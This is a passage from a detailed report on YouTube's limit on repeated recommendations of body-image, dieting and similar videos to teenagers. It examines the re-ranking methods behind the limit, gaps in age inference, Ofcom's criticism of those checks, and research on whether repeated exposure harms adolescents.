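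YouTube's descriptions suggest different answers about whether the limit depends on what YouTube recommends or what a teenager watches. "Limiting repeated recommendations" implies that YouTube counts the videos it recommends. But YouTube wrote in *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) that its recommender "automatically intervenes to break negative viewing loops", and a loop exists only once someone has watched several similar videos. If the system intervenes only after a loop forms, a teenager gets no protection during the first few videos, and one who has just opened an account may get none for some time.

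The count also needs a starting point. A limit that resets each time a teenager opens the app will miss a habit of watching two dieting videos before school, two at lunch and two in bed. YouTube also has to decide whether videos found by searching count towards the limit. If they do, a teenager who has searched for and watched several dieting videos would be recommended few or no more. If they don't, YouTube could recommend more to a teenager who had already watched ten through search.

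It is also unclear whether the limit covers the whole site or is counted separately in each part. If it is counted separately, a teenager who had reached the limit on Shorts could open Up Next and start again. A YouTube leaflet lists the homepage and Up Next as the places where recommendations appear, but not the Shorts feed, even though a teenager can watch a dozen Shorts in the time one longer video takes.

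**Reordering the list.** The last step, putting the limit into effect, fits most naturally into re-ranking, where the system considers the videos together. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier stages score each video separately. A tenth dieting video can therefore score as well as the first.

The simplest method is a fixed rule that skips any video that would exceed the limit and takes the highest-ranked one that would not. A softer method lowers the score of each further video of a limited type without excluding it. Suppose a dieting video scores 0.9 for a particular teenager and a drawing lesson scores 0.4, and the system halves a dieting video's score for every one already on the page. A second dieting video with the same starting score gets 0.45 and still ranks above the lesson, but a third gets 0.225 and ranks below it. With the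 softer method, teenagers most interested in dieting videos would see the most of them, because the videos' scores start higher for those teenagers. YouTube has not said which method it uses.

### An invented list of 20 recommendations

A longer example, with invented numbers, shows what a limit can achieve and how much it depends on the classifier. Of a teenager's 20 recommendations, the ordinary ranking picks 14 videos from the limited categories and six from elsewhere. YouTube expects the teenager to watch six minutes of each of the 14 and five minutes of each of the other six, for a total of 14 × 6 + 6 × 5 = 114 minutes.

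Now YouTube allows only one limited video in any five consecutive slots. Limited videos can go in slots 1, 6, 11 and 16, so four remain. Ten other videos replace the limited ones that were removed, and for simplicity each replacement also adds five minutes of expected viewing. Total expected viewing becomes 4 × 6 + 16 × 5 = 104 minutes.

| | Limited videos | Other videos | Expected minutes on limited videos | Expected minutes in total |
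| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 14 | 6 | 84 | 114 |
| Limit with a perfect classifier | 4 | 16 | 24 | 104 |
| Limit when the classifier misses 4 of the 14 | 8 | 12 | 48 | 108 |

With a perfect classifier, the limit cuts the teenager's expected time on limited videos by 71%, but total viewing time falls by only about 9% because the replacements are nearly as attractive as the videos they replace. Total viewing would fall further if the teenager had little interest in other videos. For example, if the teenager were expected to watch each replacement for only two minutes, the total would fall to 74 minutes.

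The last row shows what happens when the classifier overlooks four of the 14 limited videos. The system leaves those four in place and allows another four from the ten it has recognised. The teenager therefore sees eight, twice as many as the rule intends, even though the classifier has found 71% of the limited videos. The true number may be higher, because the six replacements come from further down the same teenager's ranking, where there are likely to be more dieting videos, and the classifier may overlook some of those too.

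An outside observer could not tell from the list whether the classifier or the rule was at fault. A perfect classifier would also leave eight limited videos if the rule were looser and allowed two in any five slots. YouTube would need to improve the classifier in the first case and tighten the rule in the second.

The result also depends on the other details that YouTube has not disclosed. If the 20 recommendations reach the teenager over ten short visits, two at a time, and the count restarts on each visit, the rule would allow one limited video per visit, or ten in all, even with a perfect classifier. If YouTube counts each category separately and the 14 videos are spread evenly over four categories, all 14 could stay. The teenager would see a perfect body, a shouting match, a get-rich-quick scheme and a cruel prank in turn, without any category appearing more than once in five slots.

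### YouTube's published method for varied recommendations

YouTube has published more about how it keeps the homepage varied for everyone. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) explains that many recommenders produce lists of very similar items, and that engineers usually fix this with simple rules of thumb. It describes a statistical model that replaces those rules. The model is trained on examples of what viewers preferred, and it weighs a video's appeal against its similarity to others on the page. YouTube has not said that the repeat limit uses this method, and "dispersion model" could refer to something quite different.

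A determinantal point process gives every possible set of videos a probability, which is higher when the videos are both appealing and unlike one another. According to *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012), physicists' models of fermions were the original use. Fermions are particles, such as electrons, that can't occupy the same state, so they spread out. The formula is

P(Y) ∝ det(L_Y)

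Here Y is a set of videos, ∝ means "is proportional to", and L_Y is a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each video in the set. The determinant, det, turns that table into a single number. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Re-ranking for Improving Diversity in Live Recommender Systems*, who used the method in an app store at the Chinese company Huawei, fill in the table like this:

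- for a video's own entry, where its row and column meet: qᵢ²
- for the entry shared by two different videos: α × qᵢ × qⱼ × Sᵢⱼ

Each q is the relevance score of a video from the ordinary ranking. S measures how similar two videos are, from 0 to 1, and α sets how much similarity matters. For two videos, the determinant is the product of the two entries on the diagonal minus the product of the other two:

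det = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − α²S²)

The part before the bracket increases with the videos' relevance, and the bracket shrinks as the videos become more alike. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022), a survey of such methods, summarizes the two-item case as relevance minus similarity.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a teenager's homepage has room for two videos and α is 1. One dieting video has a relevance of 0.9, another has 0.8, and their similarity is 0.9. A drawing lesson has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 to the first dieting video.

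| Pair | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two dieting videos | 0.9² × 0.8² × (1 − 0.9²) | 0.098 |
| First dieting video and drawing lesson | 0.9² × 0.6² × (1 − 0.1²) | 0.289 |

The mixed pair scores almost three times as high as the two dieting videos, although the drawing lesson is the least relevant of the three videos. If α were 0, similarity would not matter, and the two dieting videos would score higher, at 0.518 to 0.292.

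The system can't compare every possible set of videos for a real page, because choosing 20 from 300 candidates gives more than a million trillion trillion combinations. Engineers therefore use a shortcut that adds one video at a time, always the one that raises the determinant most. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (2017) includes a version that penalizes similarity only between items near each other in the list, much as the rule in the 20-slot example applies only within five consecutive slots.

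YouTube could turn this method into a repeat limit by treating any two videos covered by the limit as nearly identical whenever the viewer is a teenager. Without that change, the method spaces out algebra lessons as well as dieting videos. It also has a different purpose, which is to keep viewers interested. Wilhelm and colleagues tested the method on live homepage traffic and reported substantial short-term and long-term increases in engagement.

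In later work at YouTube with the same purpose, Wang, Soldo and colleagues arranged the homepage according to what a viewer might want at that moment. After placing a yoga video at the top, for example, their system chooses the next video as if the viewer weren't interested in the first, so it lowers its estimate that the viewer wants yoga. They tested this by estimating whether viewers wanted channels they had never watched or channels they already knew. The number of people using YouTube each day rose by 0.05%, and a measure of enjoyment rose by 0.09%.

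These results suggest that a limit may reduce watch time by less than the 10 minutes lost in the 20-slot example, because people who see a more varied page may come back more often. But as the engineers strengthened the effect, the recommendations became steadily more varied and less relevant, and daily use was highest at a middle setting. A company that wants the most daily users would choose that setting, even if it gives too little variety to a teenager who keeps watching dieting videos.

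Personalised variety may help such a teenager least. Huawei's system measures how varied each person's past downloads are and sets α lower for people with narrow tastes, on the grounds that they want more of the same. Wang, Soldo and colleagues found that their YouTube system similarly showed fewer unfamiliar channels to viewers predicted to prefer familiar ones. This is sensible for someone who only wants to watch chess, but a repeat limit has to add variety for a teenager who watches almost only body comparisons, even though the teenager's viewing history predicts that they don't want it.

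## Which young viewers do the limits reach?

YouTube applies the repeat limit and its other overrides for teenagers only when it treats the viewer as a teenager. It applies them to Google accounts, so a 14-year-old who watches on her father's account gets recommendations meant for an adult.

### How YouTube decides who is a teenager

YouTube described its age checks in the letter to Ofcom. Anyone opening a Google account first enters a date of birth, and the form doesn't let them go back and change it. YouTube treats users who say they are under 18 as minors without checking further. If the date makes the user an adult, YouTube uses age inference, in which a model estimates from account activity whether the user is under 18. YouTube said in 2025 that the model uses a person's searches, the categories of video they watch and the age of their account.

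In the last step, users whom the model classifies as under 18, or can't classify with enough confidence, can prove they are adults with a government ID, credit card details, a selfie from which software estimates their age, or age verification by email.

These checks are much better at correcting mistakes about adults than mistakes about teenagers. An adult whom YouTube takes for a teenager has a reason to produce an ID, but a teenager whom it takes for an adult has no reason to complain and never reaches that step. Whether the limits reach teenagers who lie about their age therefore depends almost entirely on the model. The model may classify a 15-year-old who mostly watches videos about weight-loss plans and get-rich-quick schemes as an adult, and these are subjects the repeat limit covers.

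It is also unclear whether the repeat limit applies while the model's estimate of a user's age is uncertain. YouTube's letter says that protections for minors apply until the model is confident that the user is an adult, but its only example is the block on age-restricted videos. The help page *Understanding YouTube's Age Assurance Protections* says the repeat limit applies once the model "determines that a user is under 18". If the limit doesn't apply before then, a 14-year-old who opens an account with a false birth date goes without it until the model has processed enough activity.

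### Where YouTube uses age inference

Google has estimated ages this way in Europe since 2020, according to *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe* (Kroeber-Riel, 2025). YouTube began using the model in the United States on 13 August 2025, starting with a small group of users, according to Android Authority's *PSA* (2025). Until then, YouTube's protections in the country had covered only users who identified themselves as teenagers, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in ETCentric's *YouTube Deploying AI to Identify and Safeguard U.S. Minors*. The repeat limit had by then been in place for 21 months without covering American teenagers whose accounts gave an adult's birth date.

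Singapore followed on 2 February 2026, according to The Star's *Google starts rolling out age-verification safeguards for under-18s in Singapore* (2026). Batam News Asia's *Google tightens age verification measures for under 18 users in Singapore* (2026) reported that Google had confirmed Brazil and Australia would be next. YouTube now lists both on its help page, along with Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and says more countries will follow soon. The repeat limit has applied worldwide since September 2024, but in a country without age inference it reaches only teenagers whose stated birth date makes them under 18.

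YouTube has not published the model's error rates. In 2025 it said the approach was "working well" in other markets, but gave no figures.

### Viewers the checks miss

Nobody has a good current figure for how many children have accounts with false birth dates. Ofcom used to survey how many children had an online profile that made them look older than they were. It cancelled the next release, *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, because it no longer considered the method feasible after its child protection codes took effect.

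There are better figures for children who watch without their own account. In September 2024 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,504 children aged 8 to 15 and published the results in *Behind the Screen* (2025). Of the 13- to 15-year-olds, 73% had used YouTube that year, more than any other service in the survey. But only 49% of those YouTube users had their own account, compared with 87% of TikTok users and 95% of Snapchat users. Some children may have confused the main site with YouTube Kids, or counted videos they watched at school.

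YouTube's own figures support this. The company told eSafety that it had about 326,000 signed-in users aged 13 to 15 in Australia in an average month. Judging by the census figures eSafety cites for slightly younger children, Australia has about 960,000 people of that age. If 73% of them use YouTube, about 700,000 do, more than twice as many as YouTube counted. Part of the gap must come from teenagers who watch only occasionally, since the survey covered nine months and YouTube's figure is monthly.

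When nobody is signed in, YouTube has no birth date or account history to judge a viewer's age by. It blocks age-restricted videos for everyone who is signed out, but it has not said that it also applies the repeat limit to them. Australia has since barred under-16s from holding accounts, and Open Terms Archive's *Age Restrictions on Internet Platforms* notes that they can still watch YouTube signed out. The repeat limit may therefore no longer apply to a 14-year-old who lost an account there.

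People who share a television often watch through one account, so their viewing is combined in one history. Age inference then assigns a single age category to, for example, a 45-year-old parent and a 13-year-old. If the account is classified as an adult's, the limits don't apply to the 13-year-old. If it is classified as a minor's, the parent can restore the adult settings with a credit card. eSafety's figures don't separate televisions from phones, so they can't show how much teenage viewing happens on shared accounts like this.

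Sharing a parent's account is common among younger children. Of the 8- to 12-year-olds who had used YouTube, 48% used a parent's account, 27% used no account and only 19% had their own. The "made for kids" label still helps these children, but the repeat limit doesn't reach those using a parent's account.

Many children under 13 use the main site. In the Australian survey, 68% of 8- to 12-year-olds had used it. Ofcom research quoted in Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* found that 84% of British children of that age use at least one of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. YouTube's terms let children of any age use the site if a parent enables it, so not all of the under-13s on it are breaking its rules.

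YouTube also uses automated systems to find channels that under-13s may own, but eSafety warns that such tools may have little data to use until a child posts or interacts. YouTube told the regulator that it had done no research in the first seven months of 2024 to estimate how many under-13s were using the site.

### Supervised accounts

YouTube doesn't have to guess whether the user of a supervised account is a child, because a parent has told it so. The parent of a child under 13 links the child's account to their own through Family Link, Google's parental control service. The parent chooses a content setting that limits which videos the child can find and play. They can also block channels and review or clear the watch history. YouTube removes or heavily restricts comments. Supervised accounts offer more videos than YouTube Kids but fewer than the ordinary site.

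The version for 13- to 17-year-olds is much looser. A parent and a teenager can choose to link their accounts, which lets the parent see information about the teenager's channel activity and receive some notifications. Either can end the link at any time. YouTube doesn't say that the repeat limit depends on this link, so a teenager who ends it should keep the limit as long as YouTube still knows their age.

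Parents can also set their children's time limit for Shorts to zero, as Ofcom (2026) noted in March. This works even if the repeat limit fails, but only on the supervised account, so it doesn't apply when a child uses a parent's phone that is signed in to the adult's account.

### How gaps in coverage change the average

In the invented list of 20 recommendations, a teenager saw 14 limited videos without the repeat limit, and eight with it when the classifier missed some. Those eight assumed that YouTube knew a teenager was watching. If YouTube recognises only 60% of teenage viewing, the average is

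0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 14 = 10.4 limited videos in 20

The limit now cuts average exposure by 26%, where full recognition would have cut it by 43%.

| Share of teenage viewing recognised | Average with the imperfect classifier | Average with a perfect classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| 49% | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| 0% | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The 49% row is based on the share of Australian 13- to 15-year-old users who have their own account. It also depends on the assumptions that these teenagers watch as much as those without accounts, that they watch only on their own account, and that YouTube gets all their ages right. Teenagers with accounts probably watch more, which would raise the share of viewing that the limits reach.

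If YouTube recognises 60% of teenagers, a perfect video classifier lowers the average to 8.0. Recognising every teenager while keeping the imperfect classifier would lower it by the same amount, so identifying teenagers can matter as much as classifying videos accurately.

The protection is also uneven. In the example, six lists in ten contain eight limited videos and the other four contain 14, the same number as without the limit. The average of 10.4 hides this difference. If most of the unrecognised viewing is by the same teenagers, such as those who gave a false birth date, they get almost no benefit.

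### The dispute over age inference

YouTube told Ofcom that it considers its layered checks "a state-of-the-art application of risk-based age assurance". Ofcom disagrees about age inference, the layer that matters most for teenagers who lie about their age. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) expressed "serious doubts" about the inference methods of some popular services. Ofcom published it in July 2026, when it opened an investigation into TikTok's age checks. Ofcom's guidance does not list age inference among the methods capable of being "highly effective", the standard in the Online Safety Act, the UK law on protecting users from online harm. Ofcom told companies that use inference to meet their child protection duties that they must switch methods or prove that theirs works.

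TikTok replied that it was confident it met its obligations and that it used inference "in line with major industry peers", according to ChinaTechNews's *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026). Ofcom has not opened a similar investigation into YouTube's age checks.

Ofcom's guidance accepts ID matching, credit card checks, facial age estimation and email-based age estimation, which are the methods YouTube offers in its last step. But Ofcom and YouTube disagree about who should have to take that step. YouTube requires it only of users its model doesn't classify as adults, so a teenager it misclassifies as an adult never faces the stronger check.

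For its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), Ofcom asked four services that infer users' ages how many users they were protecting as children, then compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' numbers were consistently lower, which suggests that they had missed many children. But Ofcom didn't name the services, so the result can't be attributed to YouTube. Ofcom's estimates also included signed-out children, while the services mostly counted accounts. For a site like YouTube, where about half of young Australian teenagers who watch have no account of their own, that difference alone could produce a large gap.

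Ofcom also objects that a model can't estimate a child's age until the child has used the service for some time. This is a strong argument against relying on inference to keep children off a service altogether, and Ofcom has said inference won't be good enough for the UK's planned ban on under-16s. The objection has less force for the repeat limit, which is meant to stop exposure from building up over time. A delay of a few days would make little difference there, but a delay of several months would allow the buildup the limit is meant to prevent. YouTube could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many known teenagers its model misses and how long it takes to identify the rest.

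### Privacy and wrongly restricted adults

Brooks (2025), in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, says that Google's method of inferring age collects no additional data because it uses information already associated with the account. Kroeber-Riel adds that requiring ID from everyone would threaten privacy and exclude people without it. But Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements* argues that inferring age gives Google and Meta an excuse to collect more data for their AI projects.

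Both objections have some merit. Inferring age spares most adults from showing a document, but Google runs the account information of everyone who claims to be an adult through its model. Someone who rarely uses their account, perhaps for privacy, gives the model less data and may still have to provide an ID. Ofcom reports that the UK's data protection regulator accepts such profiling as a way to find under-13s who get past a robust age check, but not as a substitute for that check on services that don't allow them.

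Adults whom YouTube wrongly treats as minors lose access to age-restricted videos until they prove their age. If they make videos, YouTube sets their new uploads to private by default and stops them from earning gifts on vertical livestreams. YouTube warned that some other creators would see more of their audience classed as teenagers and might earn less from advertising, because those viewers get only non-personalised ads, according to MediaPost's *YouTube To Use AI To Restrict Minors From Platform*.

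Even a low error rate could affect many people. YouTube reported about 25.5 million signed-in users in Australia in an average month of 2024, of whom about 644,000 were aged 13 to 17. If the model wrongly classed just 1% of the other users as minors, it would restrict about 248,000 people. Setting the model to class users as minors on weaker evidence would catch more teenagers but also wrongly restrict more people.

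YouTube makes this choice harder by applying all the restrictions together. An adult may reasonably resent losing access to videos or livestream income, but would hardly notice fewer dieting videos in a row. YouTube could apply the repeat limit to signed-out viewers and every account it isn't sure about, and keep the more disruptive restrictions for users with stronger signs of being under 18.

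## Why override a recommender that shows people what they watch?

Extending the repeat limit to more viewers is worthwhile only if repeated recommendations do harm. In its 2023 announcement, YouTube based the limit on an argument with four premises:

1. Some videos are harmless when someone sees just one of them.
2. Seeing many similar videos strengthens their message.
3. Teenagers are more likely than adults to think worse of themselves as a result.
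4. The ordinary ranking shows some teenagers many such videos.

The announcement credits the advisory committee for these ideas and cites no studies. It doesn't state the claim about the ranking, but the limits would be unnecessary if that claim were false. Nearly all the relevant research is about bodies, dieting and exercise, which are only some of the categories YouTube limits.

### The effect of a brief look

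Seeing idealised bodies for even a few minutes can make people less satisfied with their own. *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults* (Castellanos Silva and Steins, 2023) reports an experiment in which 226 people looked at Instagram images for three minutes. Body dissatisfaction rose among those who saw conventional beauty ideals and fell among those who saw a wider range of bodies.

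Most such experiments study adult women, but McLean, Paxton and Wertheim (2014), in *Experimental effects of exposure to media images in adolescent girls*, showed ten images to 140 girls in their seventh year of school. One group had to compare themselves with the people in the images, a second answered questions about the design, and a third answered questions about how their peers would judge appearance. The first group ended up less satisfied with their bodies than either of the others.

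Idealised images have a small average effect on how dissatisfied people are with their bodies, and mainly affect those who are already vulnerable. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?*, a study of a Chinese craze for thin waists, cites a review by Hausenblas and colleagues of experiments that measured people before and after they saw such images. Overall, dissatisfaction rose by 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), which is close to zero. Among people at risk of an eating disorder, it rose by 0.34. If scores follow a bell curve, the average at-risk person was more dissatisfied afterwards than about 63% of the at-risk group had been before. *Gender differences in gaze patterns to Instagram influencer body parts* reports that another review, of 77 studies, found an effect of 0.28 for women in general, so the size of the average effect is still in dispute.

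These effects may also fade. In *#Fitmom*, an experiment with women who had recently given birth, body-focused posts immediately raised dissatisfaction, but the difference was gone a month later. Some of the measured drop in satisfaction may also have nothing to do with bodies. According to PsyPost's *The disturbing impact of exposure to 8 minutes of TikTok videos*, Blackburn and Hogg found that satisfaction fell among young women who watched seven or eight minutes of TikTok videos promoting anorexia, but also in the comparison group, who watched videos about other things.

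YouTube is roughly right that a single video does little to most viewers. But a teenager at risk of an eating disorder may be worse off after a few minutes of watching, and YouTube's limit on repeated recommendations still lets the first videos through.

### Does repetition make it worse?

*Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception* (Bould, Noonan and colleagues, 2020) is a rare direct test of repetition. In the study, 93 women aged 18 to 30 did a five-minute memory task twice a day for a week. The task used photographs of women altered to look underweight, overweight or neither, depending on the participant's group.

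Afterwards the women judged 90 pictures of other women's bodies. Those who had spent the week with images of underweight bodies classed about six more of the 90 as overweight than the middle group did, and about six fewer as underweight. They also tended to choose a thinner ideal figure for themselves, though the evidence for this was weaker after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the women. Their satisfaction with their own bodies did not detectably change, and the results make a drop of more than about half a point on a ten-point scale unlikely.

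A week of repetition changed what the women saw as normal without making them feel worse about themselves. In the same group's earlier experiments, *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes*, a single 15-minute session did affect satisfaction. If YouTube's argument were right, we would expect the repeated sessions to affect satisfaction and the single session not to. Timing may explain some of this, since a third of the women in the longer test had finished their last session more than six hours before the final measurements. The researchers had also chosen mild images and excluded anyone with a history of eating disorders.

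Researchers still need an experiment that randomly assigns teenagers to see different numbers of these videos over several weeks. *Upward comparison predicts an increase in state body dissatisfaction after fitspiration exposure* was an experiment with images meant to inspire fitness, but it let people choose how long to look and did not record the time. TikTok users see far more than eight minutes a day, as Blackburn and Hogg point out, but this implies greater harm only if the harm keeps growing with more viewing.

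How much the repeat limit helps depends heavily on how harm grows with each video. In the earlier invented list of 20 recommendations, a limit with a perfect classifier reduced the videos in limited categories from 14 to four. The table counts one unit of harm for each harmful video.

| How harm grows | Harm from 14 videos | Harm from 4 videos | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every video adds the same amount | 14 | 4 | 71% |
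| Only the first three add any | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Only videos after the fifth add any | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The bottom row best fits YouTube's claim that one video is harmless but many are not. At least for vulnerable viewers, the other two rows better fit the experiments that found an effect within minutes.

Surveys can't show whether these videos cause distress, because distress can also lead people to watch them. *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026) reports a survey by the US National Eating Disorders Association of 2,670 people, most of whom had an eating disorder. Of those who spent less than an hour a day on social media, 2% had posted about self-harm, compared with 44% of those who spent more than six hours. More time on social media may make people more likely to post about self-harm, but people in crisis may also spend more time online, and the respondents chose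 to take part.

Studies that follow people over time provide a little more evidence. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) describes a nine-week study of 252 female students, in which those who began with more disordered eating later engaged more with videos about restrictive diets. Another study followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no effect of TikTok use on body image in either direction, but it was too small to rule one out. *Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media* (2025) also found no rise in adolescents' body dissatisfaction six months after unusually high appearance-related activity online. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* concludes that short-term effects are real, but that it remains unclear whether sustained use makes eating disorders worse.

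### Are teenagers more susceptible?

There are good reasons to expect content about appearance to affect younger adolescents more. Puberty tends to move girls' bodies away from the thin ideal at the age when their peers' opinions start to matter most. *A developmental perspective on appearance-related social media use* (2026), a study of Chinese adolescent athletes, found that preoccupation with appearance online predicted later body dissatisfaction more strongly in younger adolescents (a coefficient of 0.22) than in older ones (0.13).

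But that study compares teenagers with other teenagers, so it doesn't test YouTube's claim about how teenagers differ from adults. Few researchers have studied teenagers. *Bodies on Display* (Marano, Hasaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of social media and body image in girls and young women, and only nine examined girls aged 10 to 17. Much of the evidence that supports a limit for teenagers therefore comes from women in their twenties, which is also a reason to think the harm does not stop at 18. The British eating disorder charity Beat cites data that put the median age of onset for eating disorders at 18, the age at which YouTube's limit ends.

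The research gives more reason to treat vulnerable viewers differently from other viewers than to treat teenagers differently from adults. Age is a crude but practical substitute for vulnerability. To identify vulnerable viewers directly, YouTube would have to infer from what people watch who might have an eating disorder, which is far more intrusive than estimating their age.

### Does the recommender cause the repetition?

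The most detailed evidence comes from TikTok. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) collected the 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. According to their abstract, quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, the people with eating disorders received 146% more videos about appearance, 142% more about exercise and 335% more about dieting. They also received 4,343% more "toxic" videos (those that promote eating disorders), or about 44 times as many, though a ratio can be this large when healthy people see almost none.

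On TikTok, people with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than other users to like dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. Griffiths thinks TikTok was responding to passive signals such as watch time. If so, a teenager who keeps watching a dieting video may get another, even if they dislike it.

This comparison alone doesn't show that TikTok's algorithm started the pattern. People with eating disorders may have searched for dieting videos or followed dieting accounts before the month began. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human viewer with software that watched and liked TikTok videos on a chosen topic and skipped the rest. TikTok showed it about twice as much negative mental health content as it showed a comparison account. So TikTok's feed does repeat a subject in response to viewing, though the software was designed to make it do so.

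Users describe the same thing. For *Falling down the rabbit hole*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 young people who had experienced disordered eating and named one theme "View One, See More". Of the TikTok users surveyed in *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing*, 51.7% said they came across videos about bodies, diet or fitness without searching for them.

YouTube may differ from TikTok because its viewers also search and subscribe. Studies found that people often reached politically extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many had earlier blamed the site's recommendations. If teenagers reach dieting videos in the same way, limiting recommendations will do less than the TikTok studies suggest. Those studies are most likely to apply to Shorts, the part of YouTube most like TikTok.

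### Why watching isn't wanting

A more general case for overrides also applies to adults. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

They model the guest as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. After each video, there is a probability q that the reflective self wants another. There is also a probability p that a video is so tempting that the viewer goes straight on to the next without deciding. A video the viewer wants is worth v, and every video costs W, the value of whatever the viewer would otherwise have been doing. From these assumptions, the average net benefit of a session is

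(v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

On average, the viewer wants 1/(1 − q) videos and watches another p/(1 − p) on impulse after wanting to stop. Suppose v is 2, W is 1, and YouTube can change the feed in one of two ways.

| Feed | q | p | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Total watched | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More satisfying | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
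| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

Both changes increase viewing. A company that judged them by viewing alone would choose the tempting feed, which leaves the viewer worse off than not opening the app. The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so it makes this mistake because it misreads their behaviour, not out of greed.

Surveys like YouTube's correct some of this, but YouTube asks people to rate individual videos. A teenager could give five stars to each of ten workout videos and still regret spending the evening watching them.

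*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for people with what those people said they wanted to see. The researchers recruited 806 American adults and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, without being told which list it came from.

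They rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher than the newest ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets ranked by engagement 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets, and those ranked by engagement also expressed much more anger. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide in general but a poor one for political tweets, which supports overriding the ranking in a few categories more than abandoning it.

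Asking people what they want has its own problems. When Milli and her co-authors reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, the tweets shown were less angry and less partisan, but partisanship fell mostly because people saw fewer tweets from the other political side. A teenager with an eating disorder might ask for more dieting videos. An override for such a viewer has to rely on someone else's judgement of what is good for them, which is much easier to defend for a child than for an adult.

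### When the viewer is a child

In Kleinberg's model, the reflective self can foresee a bad session and stay away, which would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. Many adults don't manage to stay away, and a 13-year-old has had less practice. The study of Chinese athletes draws on a theory that, between about 14 and 16, sensitivity to peers' opinions is already high while self-control is still developing. If the theory is right, teenagers are more easily tempted and less able to stop.

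The harm from a mistake may also come later. Marano and her colleagues cite long-term studies that link body dissatisfaction in adolescence to later eating disorders and depression. Adults can accept that risk for themselves, but parents and schools routinely refuse to let children do so.

Still, teenagers need practice at choosing. Yalda Uhls, who advises YouTube, says the freedom to explore helps them "develop the capacity to take initiative". Her argument is much stronger for a 17-year-old than for a 12-year-old, so a limit that loosened with age would fit the evidence better than one that stays the same until 18. YouTube has not said that its limit loosens with age.

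### What the limit may cost

People recovering from eating disorders worry about losing videos that help them. One person told NEDA that social media, despite its downsides, had "kept me alive". NEDA warns that heavy restriction can push people towards less moderated sites. It wants platforms to promote harmful posts less but keep the places where people support one another. A repeat limit fits that advice fairly well because it leaves every video up.

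But a limit may also catch recovery videos, which might not always be a mistake. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) analysed 250 TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained elements that promote eating disorders, such as weight comparisons. It also found that, among 42 people with eating disorders, those who received more recovery videos tended to receive more harmful ones too, with a correlation of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Recovery videos had no clear link to better or worse symptoms, though the sample was too small to detect a modest one.

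Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews in which many participants said they used social media for practical recovery advice, while some found that supportive spaces led to harmful comparisons. YouTube could reduce the loss of useful advice by having clinicians review recovery channels and exempting the good ones from the limit.

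A limit would affect some creators more than others. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 articles about TikTok and body image. One of them, a study of 200 fitness videos, found that 49% of videos by fitness influencers treated bodies as objects to look at, compared with 5.4% of those by fitness professionals. A limit that worked well would therefore reduce influencers' teenage audiences more than trainers', as it should. The same study found that videos featuring women were more likely to promote exercise for appearance, so women might lose more teenage viewers than men who make similar videos. Creators who cover many subjects would lose few viewers. YouTube could tell creators when it classes their videos as limited and let them appeal.

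Even researchers who watch every video find the categories hard to apply. Kruger and her colleagues describe a study of 250 TikTok videos tagged #HealthyLifestyle, 14% of which contained contradictory messages. In *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* (2026), young people said they saw body ideals in videos about travel, food and everyday life. A category broad enough to include those videos could cover half of what teenagers watch. Vague boundaries matter less for a limit than for a ban, but they still make it hard for creators to know what to change.

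Teenagers also have an interest in seeing information that adults might prefer they didn't. Search only partly meets that need, because YouTube has attributed most viewing to recommendations, and people can't search for something they don't know exists. NEDA notes that online communities matter most to those who feel isolated offline, including gay and transgender young people. A repeat limit preserves teenagers' access to such information better than a demotion would, as long as the first video on a subject still gets through. A teenager probably loses little information by missing the tenth video with the same message.

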